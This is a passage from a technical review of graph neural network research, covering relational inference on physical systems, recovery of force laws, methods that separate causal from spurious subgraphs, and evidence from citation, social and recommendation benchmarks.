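Webb and colleagues found another problem when they trained NRI in the usual way, as an autoencoder that reconstructs its own input. The encoder sometimes used the edge types to encode the trajectory itself, and edge accuracy often stayed at chance level. To address this, they gave the encoder the first half of each trajectory and had the decoder predict the second half. A compressed copy of the first half helps little with this prediction, while the interactions are useful because they stay the same throughout.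 The graph autoencoders described earlier reconstruct the network they receive, so they have no second half to predict.

### How the results have held up

NRI has many successors. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) lists versions for interactions that change over time, directed interactions, and graphs that the researcher expects to be sparse. *Benchmarking Structural Inference Methods for Interacting Dynamical Systems with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) compared NRI and four newer neural methods with eight older methods on graphs of 15 to 100 nodes, which imitate 11 kinds of real network, including social networks and food webs.

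Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen pair of nodes without an edge, so guessing gives 50%. For charged particles, it compares repelling pairs with attracting ones. The last column of the table shows ppcor, a classical method that measures the correlation between two nodes after accounting for the others. ppcor can handle only one number per node. The gene activity scores come from the project's website, *Benchmarking on Raw Trajectories* by Benchmarking Structural Inference Methods.

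| Data | Nodes | NRI | Best neural method | ppcor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 15 | 93.4 | 94.8 | – |
| Springs | 100 | 80.5 | 82.8 | – |
| Charged particles | 15 | 72.1 | 75.8 | – |
| Charged particles | 100 | 64.4 | 69.4 | – |
| Simulated brain activity, one number per node | 15 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 93.2 |
| Simulated brain activity, one number per node | 100 | 56.9 | 58.7 | 92.5 |
| Gene activity in real cells | 36 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 55.3 |

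The near-perfect spring result doesn't carry over to larger networks with realistic shapes. For spring systems shaped like social networks, NRI's score falls from 93.3 with 15 nodes to 71.8 with 100. The brain simulation uses a simple linear rule in which each node drifts towards the values of its neighbours. This probably suits ppcor, a classical correlation method, but it is still sobering that ppcor beats all five neural methods by over 20 points.

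Noise lowers NRI's scores even more. On the 15-node brain networks, NRI scored 99.8 with clean data, 73.0 at the lowest of five noise levels and 50.7 at the third. Over the same range, ppcor fell from 96.1 to 90.9.

On the real cells, none of the 13 methods scored above 57.2. The methods may not be the only reason for the low scores. Wang and colleagues scored them against a database of known interactions, which may not exactly match the interactions active in these cells. The trajectories were also reconstructed from different cells at five points in time.

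A newer method recovers simulated systems much better. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, argue that models like NRI go wrong because they jump from one observation to the next. If Anna influences Ben and Ben influences Carla between two observations, Anna's earlier state helps to predict Carla's later one, and the model may add a false edge between them. Their method, NOGI, instead learns the rate of change at every moment, in the form

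$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F(x_i) + \sum_j A_{ji}\, G(x_i, x_j)$$

where $F$ describes what a node does by itself, $G$ how one node affects another, and $A_{ji}$ how strongly $j$ affects $i$. NOGI implements this equation in a slightly more flexible form and penalises large edge weights.

Sun and colleagues tested it on springs, oscillators, gene regulation and neurons, with two kinds of random graph for each. With 100 nodes, its AUROC was 1.00 in seven of the eight cases and 0.98 in the other. NRI, which they ran only with 10 nodes, scored between 0.50 and 0.86.

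The comparison is somewhat uneven, because NOGI learns a single graph for all the training trajectories, whereas NRI's encoder must infer one from each trajectory. NOGI also finds how strongly nodes are linked but not which of several relations links them, so it doesn't solve the problem that Webb and colleagues posed. The simulated systems follow the equation above, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems may not.

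### Force laws inside the messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried to recover the forces between particles, whereas NRI infers the type of interaction. They simulated four or eight particles under known force laws, such as gravity and springs. A GNN received each particle's position, velocity, mass and charge at one instant and learned to predict its acceleration from training data that did not include the forces. One network computed a message $e_k$ for every pair, the model summed the messages arriving at particle $i$, and a second network $\phi$ turned the sum into an acceleration.

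There is a simple argument for why the messages should nevertheless contain the forces. Ignore mass for the moment, so that acceleration equals total force, and suppose that the model predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With a single neighbour that exerts force $f_1$, we have $\phi(v_i, e_1) = f_1$, where $v_i$ is the state of the receiving particle. With two neighbours,

$$\phi(v_i, e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2 = \phi(v_i, e_1) + \phi(v_i, e_2)$$

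So applying $\phi$ to a sum of messages gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding up. For a continuous function, this means that $\phi$ multiplies the message by some matrix $M_i$. If the messages have as many components as the forces, two in a plane or three in space, the matrix is invertible and

$$e_k = M_i^{-1} f_k$$

*SymTorch* (2026) repeats this derivation with the same condition on the number of message components. The argument fails without this condition, because a model of motion in a plane with three-component messages could store the force in two components and anything in the third, as long as $\phi$ ignores the third.

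The messages are the forces only up to a linear transformation, so they may mix the horizontal and vertical parts, as the sum-and-difference channels mix work and family. This matters less for forces because the choice of axes in space is arbitrary. The transformation may also depend on the receiving particle. For example, one of the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues extracted for gravity contains the sending particle's mass but not the receiving particle's, so this message is the acceleration that a neighbour causes rather than the force.

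The researchers compared four versions of the model. The standard version has 100 message components, and the bottleneck version has exactly two or three. The other two have about 100 components and a penalty meant to limit how many the network uses. One penalizes the absolute size of the messages (L1), and the other penalizes their divergence from a standard normal distribution (KL). For each version, the researchers took the two or three most active components and measured how well a linear combination of the true force components fitted each, using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit.

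| Force | Dimensions | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.032 |
| Spring | 3 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| Gravity, $1/r^2$ | 2 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 | 0.004 |
| Gravity, $1/r^2$ | 3 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 | 0.002 |
| Electric charge | 2 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 | 0.016 |
| Electric charge | 3 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 | 0.013 |

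The bottleneck version matches the forces closely in every case, while the standard version never does. The L1 penalty works just as well for springs and gravity but fails completely for charges. Prediction error does not reveal this failure. On charges in three dimensions, the L1 model had the lowest error of the four models (0.94, against 0.99 for the bottleneck), although its most active components were almost unrelated to the force.

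Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for short formulas, to describe the most active message component. In eight tests, which included another force law, it recovered the right law all eight times from the bottleneck version, six times from L1, four from KL and never from the standard version. They also applied the L1 model to simulated dark matter. The formula they extracted predicted the density around clumps of dark matter better than a hand-designed one (an error of 0.088 against 0.121), but they had no known true formula to compare it with.

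### Why recovery works better here than on static graphs

One advantage of physical systems is that they can be observed over time. In Kipf and colleagues' simulations, a spring stays in place for 49 time steps while the objects move, so the model observes the same hidden relation many times in different circumstances. In Anna's network, the one edge between her and Ben is a single observation. Cranmer and colleagues could use snapshots only because they supplied the true accelerations, which normally have to be worked out from a series of observations.

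Every spring also follows the same formula in all 50,000 training simulations, so a single network can learn it from every pair of objects. This keeps the meaning of each edge type stable, because if NRI swapped its two types in one simulation, the decoder would apply the wrong formula and predict the wrong paths.

Perhaps most importantly, the models have the same form as the mechanism, because they add up messages as the physical system adds up forces. *GraIP* (2026), a framework for inferring a graph from its effects, similarly recommends message passing as a model of such dynamics because it "mimics the generative process". It also warns that such problems may have more than one solution, which is why extra restrictions help. *FORCE* (2026), a model that learns physics from video, adds another restriction by making the forces between two objects equal and opposite. FactorGCN has much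 less information to learn from on ZINC, because it predicts only one number per molecule and many different ways of weighting the bonds could produce the same number.

The researchers also gave NRI the correct number of edge types and the bottleneck model the correct number of force components. Nobody knows how many kinds of relation a social network has, and the L1 results on charges show that a sparsity penalty does not reliably find the right number.

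Social data could have some of these advantages. If the website recorded everyone's activity hour by hour, a model might be able to tell colleagues from relatives, because colleagues might affect each other mostly on working days and relatives mostly on holidays. But people don't all respond to a colleague according to one formula, and they join and leave the site. *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (2026) points out that current NRI models assume that every object is present at every time step and that every system in the training data has the same number of objects.

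## Tests of whether a model separates causes from spurious patterns

Some methods only divide a graph into a part that causes its label and a part that is correlated with the label in the training data, without trying to recover every factor. For example, whether a molecule causes mutations may depend on its nitro groups. If most of the mutagenic molecules in a dataset also contain a certain carbon ring, the ring is a spurious pattern. A model that relies on the ring will predict well only as long as rings and nitro groups occur together.

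To test whether a model separates causes from spurious patterns, researchers need to know only one cause per graph, not the values of every factor. Even so, most of the tests measure the model's predictions rather than the causal and spurious parts it separates.

### How DisC splits a graph

In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with an obvious spurious pattern. They took images of handwritten digits, gave each digit a usual background colour, and turned every image into a graph of up to 75 patches. Each patch is a node whose features are its position and average colour, and edges link nearby patches. At a bias of 0.9, for instance, 90% of the zeros have a red background and the rest have a random colour. In the unbiased test set, colour is unrelated to the digit.

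A GCN trained at a bias of 0.95 correctly classified only 13.5% of the unbiased test digits, where guessing would give 10%. It had mostly learned the colours, even though the shape of the digit determines the label perfectly.

DisC, Fan and colleagues' method, tries to prevent this in five steps:

1. A small network reads the features of the two nodes at the ends of an edge and outputs a weight $c_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The edge has weight $c_{ij}$ in the "causal" subgraph and $1 - c_{ij}$ in the "bias" subgraph.
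2. One GNN turns the causal subgraph into a representation $z_c$, and another turns the bias subgraph into $z_b$. Each branch has its own classifier, which reads $z_c$ and $z_b$ together, but its errors train only the GNN of its own branch.
3. The bias branch learns with the loss $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that its classifier gives to the correct label. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each graph's influence on training by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for a graph with $p = 0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p = 0.1$. The bias branch therefore learns mainly from graphs that it already gets right, and early in training these tend to be the ones with the usual colour.
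4. The causal branch concentrates on the graphs that the bias branch gets wrong. Its loss for each graph has the weight

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_b}{\text{CE}_b + \text{CE}_c}$$

where $\text{CE}_b$ and $\text{CE}_c$ are the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers. If the causal classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, $W$ is 0.13 when the bias classifier gives it 0.9, and 0.77 when the bias classifier gives it 0.1.

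5. Later in training, DisC also swaps the $z_b$ of different graphs at random. The causal classifier must still predict the label of the graph that supplied $z_c$, while the bias classifier must predict the label of the graph that supplied $z_b$. Colour no longer helps the causal classifier if only $z_b$ contains it.

The table shows accuracy on the unbiased digits, in percent, for the version of DisC built on GCN.

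| Bias in training | GCN | FactorGCN | DisC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50.4 | 72.3 | 82.6 |
| 0.9 | 29.0 | 62.4 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 42.5 | 63.5 |

DisC also works with background colours that never appeared in training (65.5% at a bias of 0.95, against 11.9% for GCN). Its advantage is smaller on a similar dataset of clothing images. At a bias of 0.8, it adds about 3 points to GCN and nothing to GCNII, a deeper GNN.

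Fan and colleagues' evidence about the parts themselves is mostly visual. In their drawings, the heaviest edges of the causal subgraph trace the digit. In two-dimensional maps of the representations, $z_c$ clusters by digit and $z_b$ by colour. Such maps can hide weaker information, so training a classifier to predict the colour from $z_c$ would be a more direct test. Counting how many of the heaviest edges lie inside the digit would also be easy.

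The edge weights can't explain the separation by themselves, because both subgraphs keep all the node features and the causal GNN still receives every background colour. If $z_c$ contains little colour, the losses and the swapping must be responsible. The weights do carry some useful information, though. Fan and colleagues removed the edges to which DisC gave the lowest weights, then trained other GNNs on the weighted graphs, and those GNNs became more accurate.

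DisC also assumes that the spurious pattern is easier to learn than the cause. This is true of coloured backgrounds, but a cause such as a nitro group, which has only three atoms, may be easier to learn than a spurious pattern such as a complicated ring system. The bias branch would then tend to learn the cause.

### The Spurious-Motif test

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test in which the cause is a piece of the graph's structure. Each graph in the Spurious-Motif dataset combines a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) with a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label. In the training data, each motif appears with one particular base with probability $b$ and with each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. In the test data, motifs and bases are combined at random.

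Their method, DIR, uses a GNN to score every edge and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones as the "rationale". It combines each rationale with the leftover parts of other graphs and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\, \text{Var}_s(R_s)$$

where $R_s$ is the prediction error when the leftover part is $s$. The second term penalises a model whose error depends on the leftover part.

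Wu and colleagues, unlike Fan and colleagues, scored the selected part against the true cause. Their score, Precision@5, is the share of the five highest-ranked edges that belong to the motif. Top-k Pool, which selects nodes by learned scores, scored best among the four other methods on this measure.

| Training bias $b$ | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DIR | Precision@5, Top-k Pool | Precision@5, DIR |
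|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 43.0% | 47.0% | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 45.5% | 0.207 | 0.255 |
| 0.7 | 38.9% | 43.4% | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 39.9% | 0.148 | 0.192 |

DIR has the best scores in every row, but it doesn't isolate the motif. At a bias of 0.9, only about one of its top five edges belongs to the true cause. A house has six edges, so a random ranking would score about 0.17 in a graph of average training size (35 edges) and 0.05 in one of average test size (131 edges).

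DIR couldn't isolate the motif in the larger graphs even with a perfect ranking, because it always keeps 25% of the edges. In a graph with 131 edges, this gives a rationale of about 33 edges, at least 27 of which lie outside a house motif. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest sufficient rationale, but finding it is computationally intractable in general, so they fixed the fraction of edges to keep.

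They also decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set without the spurious correlation. A user with only biased data wouldn't have this help.

DIR does not have this advantage on the coloured digits, where Fan and colleagues measured its accuracy at about 10%, the same as guessing. They attribute this to DIR's fixed threshold and its use of the ordinary cross-entropy loss to capture the bias.

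### Why accuracy is indirect evidence

If a model ignores the spurious pattern, its accuracy should hold up when the correlation disappears. It is much less certain that a model whose accuracy holds up has correctly separated the causes from the spurious pattern.

A model can be accurate even if the part of the graph it identifies as causal contains too much or too little. If that part includes both the house and the tree, a classifier may learn to ignore the tree. A model also needs only the triangle of the roof to tell a house from a cycle, so it could leave out the rest of the house without making a mistake.

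Accuracy can also be low for reasons unrelated to the split. In the balanced version of Spurious-Motif, no base is correlated with the label, yet ordinary training reaches only 43% accuracy. The main difficulty may be that the test graphs are more than three times as large as the training graphs. DIR's 40% accuracy at a bias of 0.9 therefore reflects both errors from the spurious pattern and errors that would occur anyway.

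A drop in accuracy when test data differ from training data doesn't prove that a model learned a spurious correlation. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference*. They trained GNNs on graphs in which every element was associated with the label, so there was no spurious pattern to learn. The models did well on similar test graphs, but their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added unrelated elements to the test data.

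### Driving the prediction and driving the outcome

Part of a graph may affect a model's prediction without affecting the real outcome. Deleting a nitro group from a molecule's graph shows how a trained model's prediction changes. But to find out whether the group causes mutations, a chemist has to make the molecule without the group and test it on bacteria.

Suppose a model selects the tree in a Spurious-Motif graph and predicts "house" from it. If we replace the tree with a ladder, the prediction changes, but the correct label doesn't, because the graph still contains the house. An explanation that names the tree is therefore right about what the model used but wrong about what determines the label.

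DIR's final classifier receives only the selected edges, which ties the prediction to the rationale. But the GNN that selects those edges processes the whole graph first, so the base can still influence the prediction by changing which edges the GNN selects. DisC's design is looser, because its causal classifier also receives $z_b$. The swaps discourage the classifier from using $z_b$, but the architecture doesn't prevent it.

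In Spurious-Motif, the researchers made the motif determine the label, so comparing the rationale with the motif tests whether the model found the real cause. Wu and colleagues' real datasets have no such built-in rule to check against. In film reviews, DIR highlights phrases such as "majestic achievement" as reasons for a positive rating, which seems plausible, but readers have to rely on intuition to judge whether it is right. For molecules that may block HIV, the evidence is a small gain in predictive performance (a score of 77.1, against 76.2 for ordinary training).

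Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some causes can't be cut out of a graph. Suppose several house-shaped subgraphs determine the label, and their arrangement in a ring is the spurious pattern. Removing the ring may also damage the houses.

### When the data cannot identify the cause

DIR's theorem that its objective leads to the true cause assumes that exactly one part of the graph has a stable relation to the label. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, studied what happens when a method must find the stable part without knowing each graph's environment, such as the laboratory or year it came from.

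In the simplest model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal subgraph indicates the wrong label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while the spurious subgraph does so with probability $\beta$, which varies across environments.

If $\alpha = 0.2$ in two environments, while $\beta = 0.1$ in one and $\beta = 0.3$ in the other, someone who knows the environments can see which subgraph has the constant error rate. But if we mix the two datasets in equal parts and discard the environment labels, both subgraphs disagree with the label 20% of the time. Exchanging their roles would give exactly the same data, so the right subgraph is not identifiable. Any algorithm that picks the right subgraph in one case must pick the wrong one in the other, however much data it has.

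Methods such as DIR try to create new environments by recombining parts of graphs. Chen and colleagues show that this can reinforce the error of a model that has confused causal and spurious subgraphs. Suppose the causal subgraph indicates the wrong label 25% of the time and the spurious one does so 15% of the time on average. Such a model keeps each spurious subgraph with its label and attaches a causal subgraph from a random graph. In the recombined data, the causal subgraph is wrong 50% of the time, so it is useless for predicting the label, while the spurious subgraph is still wrong only 15% of the time. DisC's swaps carry a similar risk, which may be why Fan and colleagues begin them only after the two representations have had time to separate.

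Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to exclude these failures:

- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious subgraph, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the causal subgraph's relation stays the same.
- Variation consistency: the spurious subgraph is more strongly related to the label than the cause in every environment, or less strongly in every environment. (Their formula requires only that the strengths differ, which the example with 0.1 and 0.3 satisfies, but their explanation makes clear that the order must not change.)

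These assumptions still aren't enough to identify which subgraph is the cause if the environments are unknown. The table gives two possible worlds that satisfy both assumptions. Each entry is the probability that the motif or the base doesn't match the label.

| | World A: motif | World A: base | World B: motif | World B: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Environment 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
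| Equal mixture | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Worlds A and B have identical mixtures, although the motif is the cause in A and the base is the cause in B. Identifying the cause therefore also requires knowing whether it is the stronger or the weaker pattern.

Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, gets this information from an assistant model, which must be sensitive to changes in environment. If the assistant relies on the spurious pattern, the graphs it misclassifies are those in which the pattern fails. GALA then looks for a subgraph shared by the correctly and incorrectly classified graphs with the same label. The choice of assistant involves an assumption about the cause, much as DisC's loss does.

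### Merging many elements into one cause

All these methods treat the causal subgraph as a single variable, although it consists of many nodes and edges. Gao and colleagues examine whether this is justified. Causal inference usually relies on two assumptions. The Markov assumption is that a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independencies except those the Markov assumption implies.

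Merging variables can break the Markov assumption. Suppose Anna's job leads to her friendship with Carla, and her friendship with Ben leads to his job because she recommends him. If we merge the two jobs into one variable and the two friendships into another, each merged variable affects the other. A causal graph without cycles can show only one of these directions, so it may imply independencies that don't hold.

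Gao and colleagues sometimes overstate this result. They call the violation inevitable in their introduction, but they prove only that it occurs "in certain cases", using a counterexample of this kind. The argument about faithfulness is a single sentence. In Spurious-Motif, the merging is harmless because the label depends on the motif as a whole.

They also prove that one can merge variables safely under two conditions:

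- A merged variable that directly causes the label must not contain both a direct cause and a direct effect of some other variable.
- Direct causes of the label must not be merged with anything else.

Checking these conditions requires already knowing much of what the model is supposed to discover. DIR selects a fixed share of a graph's edges as the rationale. Whenever that share is larger than the motif, the rationale includes part of the base, which violates the condition on direct causes.

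The alternative is to treat every node and edge as a separate variable and intervene on them. For interventions on one variable at a time, Gao and colleagues give a lower bound of

$$\left\lceil \frac{n - r}{2} \right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of variables and $r$ counts certain groups of variables that are all directly linked to each other (maximal cliques). One takes the smallest value over all causal graphs that fit the data equally well. Intervening on several variables at once reduces the number.

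They estimate that the citation network Citeseer would require several thousand interventions, but the number depends on how densely the variables influence each other. The bound would be about $n/2$ interventions if every variable were directly linked to every other ($r = 1$), and one if the variables formed a single chain ($r = n-1$).

### Experiments with the RWG data

To test their theory, Gao and colleagues built RWG, a generator of artificial graphs that resemble molecules and citation networks. It has 90 adjustable elements, including 26 molecular motifs and 25 rules for citations. By their count, Spurious-Motif has six. Researchers using RWG choose which elements determine the label and which are correlated with it only in training. For example, a benzene ring might determine the label while a chain of atoms is the misleading pattern.

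In one experiment, a spurious pattern lowered the accuracy of six models, and replacing it with the same fixed piece in every graph restored almost all of the lost accuracy. In another, the researchers left part of the spurious pattern in place, as if they had mistaken it for part of the cause, and accuracy fell as this part grew. Both results fit the theory but support it only weakly, because even without the theory one would expect a misleading pattern to do more harm the more of it remains.

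The RWG results also don't show a clear advantage for causal methods. On the molecule-like graphs with a 70% spurious correlation, DIR scored 49.0%, two other causal methods scored 45.5% and 52.2%, and GIN, an ordinary GNN, scored 50.5%. The standard deviations for DIR and GIN were above 5 points. A filter that Gao and colleagues designed to suppress redundant features raised most of these scores, including those of the ordinary GNNs.

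These experiments measure only accuracy. Because RWG records which elements determine the label, researchers could also check whether DIR's rationale contains the benzene ring and how much else it contains.

### CD-GNN on graphs whose linked nodes differ

*Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies DisC's approach to networks in which linked nodes tend to have different labels, as when scammers mostly contact ordinary users. Its model, CD-GNN, splits each node's neighbourhood into a causal part and a "shortcut" part. It reuses DisC's losses and swaps, and adds a penalty on dependence between the two parts. It splits node features as well as edges, which fixes the flaw that lets colour into DisC's causal subgraph.

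Wang and colleagues motivate the model with artificial graphs that contain repeated motifs. They gradually changed the labels until many neighbouring nodes had different labels. On one dataset, GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5%, while an explanation tool still highlighted the same cycle. They conclude that the cycle had become a misleading shortcut. But every node in these graphs has the same features, so a GNN can use only structure to predict labels. Changing the labels may have removed most of the relation between structure and label, leaving little for any model to learn.

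Wang and colleagues tested only ordinary GNNs on these graphs, not CD-GNN. They report CD-GNN's accuracy on seven real networks, and it ranked first on six of them. It led by 8.7 points on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, but by only 0.01 points on Questions, where nearly all the models scored about 97.2%. The true causal subgraphs in these networks are unknown, so they could not check whether the parts CD-GNN separated matched the real causes.

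The accuracy gains here are even weaker evidence than those in Spurious-Motif that a model has identified causes, because the training and test nodes come from the same network. A pattern that is only correlated with the label in training will usually still predict the label in testing.

CD-GNN's theorem shows that the causal branch preserves more information about the label, but it assumes that training has already made this branch nearly independent of the shortcut and that the shortcut part has captured the harmful motif. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect training to achieve this separation.

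### HyperCD and the source of a rumour

*HyperCD* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for identifying who started a rumour. The model uses hypergraphs, in which one link can join any number of people, such as the members of a group chat. It takes several snapshots of who has heard the rumour and estimates the probability that each person was a source.

HyperCD encodes the snapshots as two parts, $Z_p$ for the spreading process and $Z_e$ for noise. It predicts the sources from $Z_p$. One loss term divides the error of this prediction by the error of a similar prediction from $Z_e$, so training makes $Z_p$ good at locating sources and $Z_e$ bad at it. Another term reduces the mutual information between $Z_p$ and $Z_e$.

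Kang and colleagues simulated the spreading on six datasets, so they knew the true sources. HyperCD's F-score, which penalizes both missed sources and false alarms, was on average 7.8% higher than the best competing method's. Removing the separation module lowered the F-score from 0.919 to 0.842 on one dataset and from 0.883 to 0.767 on another.

They also tested each part separately, which goes further than the CD-GNN evaluation. Predictions from $Z_p$ located the sources well, while those from $Z_e$ were about as accurate as random guessing. The $Z_p$ result compares the learned part with a known cause, because the sources started the process that produced the snapshots. But the loss had trained $Z_e$ to fail at this task, so its failure doesn't show that it contains the noise.

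Kang and colleagues generated the noise themselves by adding random amounts to the infection probabilities, so they could have checked whether $Z_e$ tracks it. Without this check, it remains possible that $Z_e$ contains almost nothing and $Z_p$ contains both the signal and the noise. A nearly empty $Z_e$ would also explain why the mutual information between the parts fell to nearly zero.

The noise also differs from a spurious pattern because it averages zero and, as Kang and colleagues describe it, has no connection to the choice of sources. It makes the sources harder to find, but it doesn't systematically point to the wrong people the way a red background points to the digit zero. The experiment therefore tests whether HyperCD can cope with random noise, not whether it would resist a misleading correlation.

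## Evidence from citation, social and recommendation networks

Real networks rarely come with a list of true factors, because no citation index or online shop records all the reasons behind its links. Papers on disentangled models instead rely on indirect evidence: prediction accuracy, correlation plots, two-dimensional maps and case studies. Most claims that these models are interpretable in practice depend on such evidence.

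### Accuracy on citation networks

In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the nodes are scientific articles and the edges are citations. A model gets 20 labelled articles per research area and predicts the area of the others. In 2019, Ma and colleagues reported that DisenGCN beat GCN and GAT on all three networks, using the usual fixed set of labelled articles. In the LGD-GCN paper, Guo and colleagues reran DisenGCN on ten random sets and compared it with published scores for the other models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

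| Labelled articles | Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Fixed | GAT | 83.0 | 72.5 | 79.0 |
| Fixed | DisenGCN | 83.7 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| Random | GCN | 81.5 | 71.9 | 77.8 |
| Random | GAT | 81.8 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Random | DisenGCN | 81.4 | 69.5 | 79.1 |

With the fixed choice of labelled articles, DisenGCN led GCN by 1.5 to 3.1 points. With random choices, it is practically level with GCN on Cora, 2.4 points behind on Citeseer and 1.3 points ahead on Pubmed. The standard deviations are between 1.3 and 2.9 points, so the differences on Cora and Pubmed could easily be due to chance. A lead that depends on which articles are labelled is a weak basis for claims about latent factors, although Guo and colleagues may not have found DisenGCN's best settings.

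The graph also seems to matter least on Pubmed, where DisenGCN stayed ahead. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a well-tuned MLP, which ignores the citations, nearly solves Pubmed but does substantially worse than graph methods on Cora and Citeseer.

Ma and colleagues offered an explanation for their original gain that doesn't involve matching factors. DisenGCN may make better use of depth, since it had five layers while GCN and GAT had two. They also noted that most articles in these networks are linked only to articles in the same area. If all of an article's neighbours are about databases, a plain average identifies the area, so the model gains little from distinguishing citations that acknowledge a method, a dataset or a colleague.

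Even a large and stable gain in accuracy wouldn't show that the channels match real factors. Separating citations of methods from citations of datasets might add five points, but so might separating old articles from recent ones, and only the first separation would explain why one article cites another.

### Social networks and whole graphs

Disentanglement might help more on social networks, where people have several interests at once. BlogCatalog links 10,312 bloggers, each of whom can be labelled with several of 39 interests. Ma and colleagues reported relative gains of about 10% to 20% over the best competing method in most cases on this network and two others.

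Later work on the same kind of task suggests that such gains can come from tuning. In *Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification*, Xiao and Zhang (2026) added standard techniques such as normalisation and skip connections to ordinary GNNs. The tuned GNNs outperformed CorGCN, a recent model that splits the graph into a separate subgraph for each label, on four of five datasets. On BlogCatalog, a tuned GCN reached a macro-AUC of 61.5, against 54.5 for CorGCN and 50 for guessing, though the GCN's score varied by 5.2 points between runs. On another dataset, tuning raised GCN's score from 90.7 to 93.3, above CorGCN's 91.8.

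Xiao and Zhang didn't test DisenGCN, and their version of BlogCatalog has node features that Ma and colleagues' version lacked, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But anyone who compared CorGCN only with the untuned GCN would have credited the one-point gain to the splitting. The same pattern appears outside disentanglement research. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned older GNNs matched or beat graph transformers, a newer type of model, on 17 of 18 benchmarks.

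FactorGCN's record on real graphs is similar. Yang and colleagues tested how well it classified whole graphs from IMDB-B and COLLAB, which contain collaboration networks of actors and researchers, and from MUTAG, which contains molecules. When a reviewer asked for significance tests against the second-best method, all three p-values were above 0.25. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore described FactorGCN as on par with the best methods on these datasets. Its clear advantages were on the synthetic graphs and on ZINC.

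These datasets may also distinguish poorly between methods. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that simple methods such as MLPs perform about as well as GNNs on benchmarks of this type. A tie on such a dataset is therefore not evidence against FactorGCN's factors either.

### Maps and correlation plots

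Papers often show a model's representations as a map in which each node is a point and similar nodes should lie close together. Guo and colleagues drew such maps for Cora and Citeseer and coloured the points by research area. LGD-GCN's map has tighter and better separated groups than DisenGCN's, which they attribute to LGD-GCN's more informative channels. But the colours are the labels that the model learned to predict. Any network that classifies articles well, even one with a single channel, will tend to produce such a map, so the map mostly repeats the accuracy result.

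t-SNE, a popular method for drawing maps of data, can also show groups that don't exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the map shows two clear clusters although all the original points are almost equally far apart. In another example, the data split easily into two clusters, apart from one deliberately placed point, but the map shows a shapeless blob. Since t-SNE can hide real clusters as well as show false ones, this is another reason not to judge DisenGCN by the t-SNE map in which its channels look mixed.

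Correlation plots have a different weakness on real networks, where nobody knows what the correct plot looks like. Ma et al. and Guo et al. drew theirs for synthetic graphs with independent factors, so a faithful model should produce separate blocks. Real factors may be correlated, in which case very clearly separated blocks might mean that the model's factors don't match the real ones.

### Reading intents from purchases

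Online shops and review sites want to know why people choose things. Their data form a bipartite graph, with an edge between a user and an item for every purchase or visit. If Anna went to one restaurant for its prices and to another because it was near her office, the graph records both visits as the same kind of edge, without her reasons.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Graph Collaborative Filtering*, adapted neighbourhood routing to this problem. They call the hidden reasons "intents", and their examples are passing the time, matching a particular interest, and shopping for one's family. Their model, DGCF, gives every user and item 64 learned numbers and usually divides them into four channels of 16, one per intent. It then works as follows:

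1. Every edge starts with the same score for each intent. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so each intent begins with a weight of 0.25.
2. In each channel $k$, the user's vector $\mathbf{u}_k$ becomes a weighted sum of the vectors $\mathbf{i}_k$ of the items that the user chose.
3. The score of the edge between user $u$ and item $i$ rises if the item resembles this sum:

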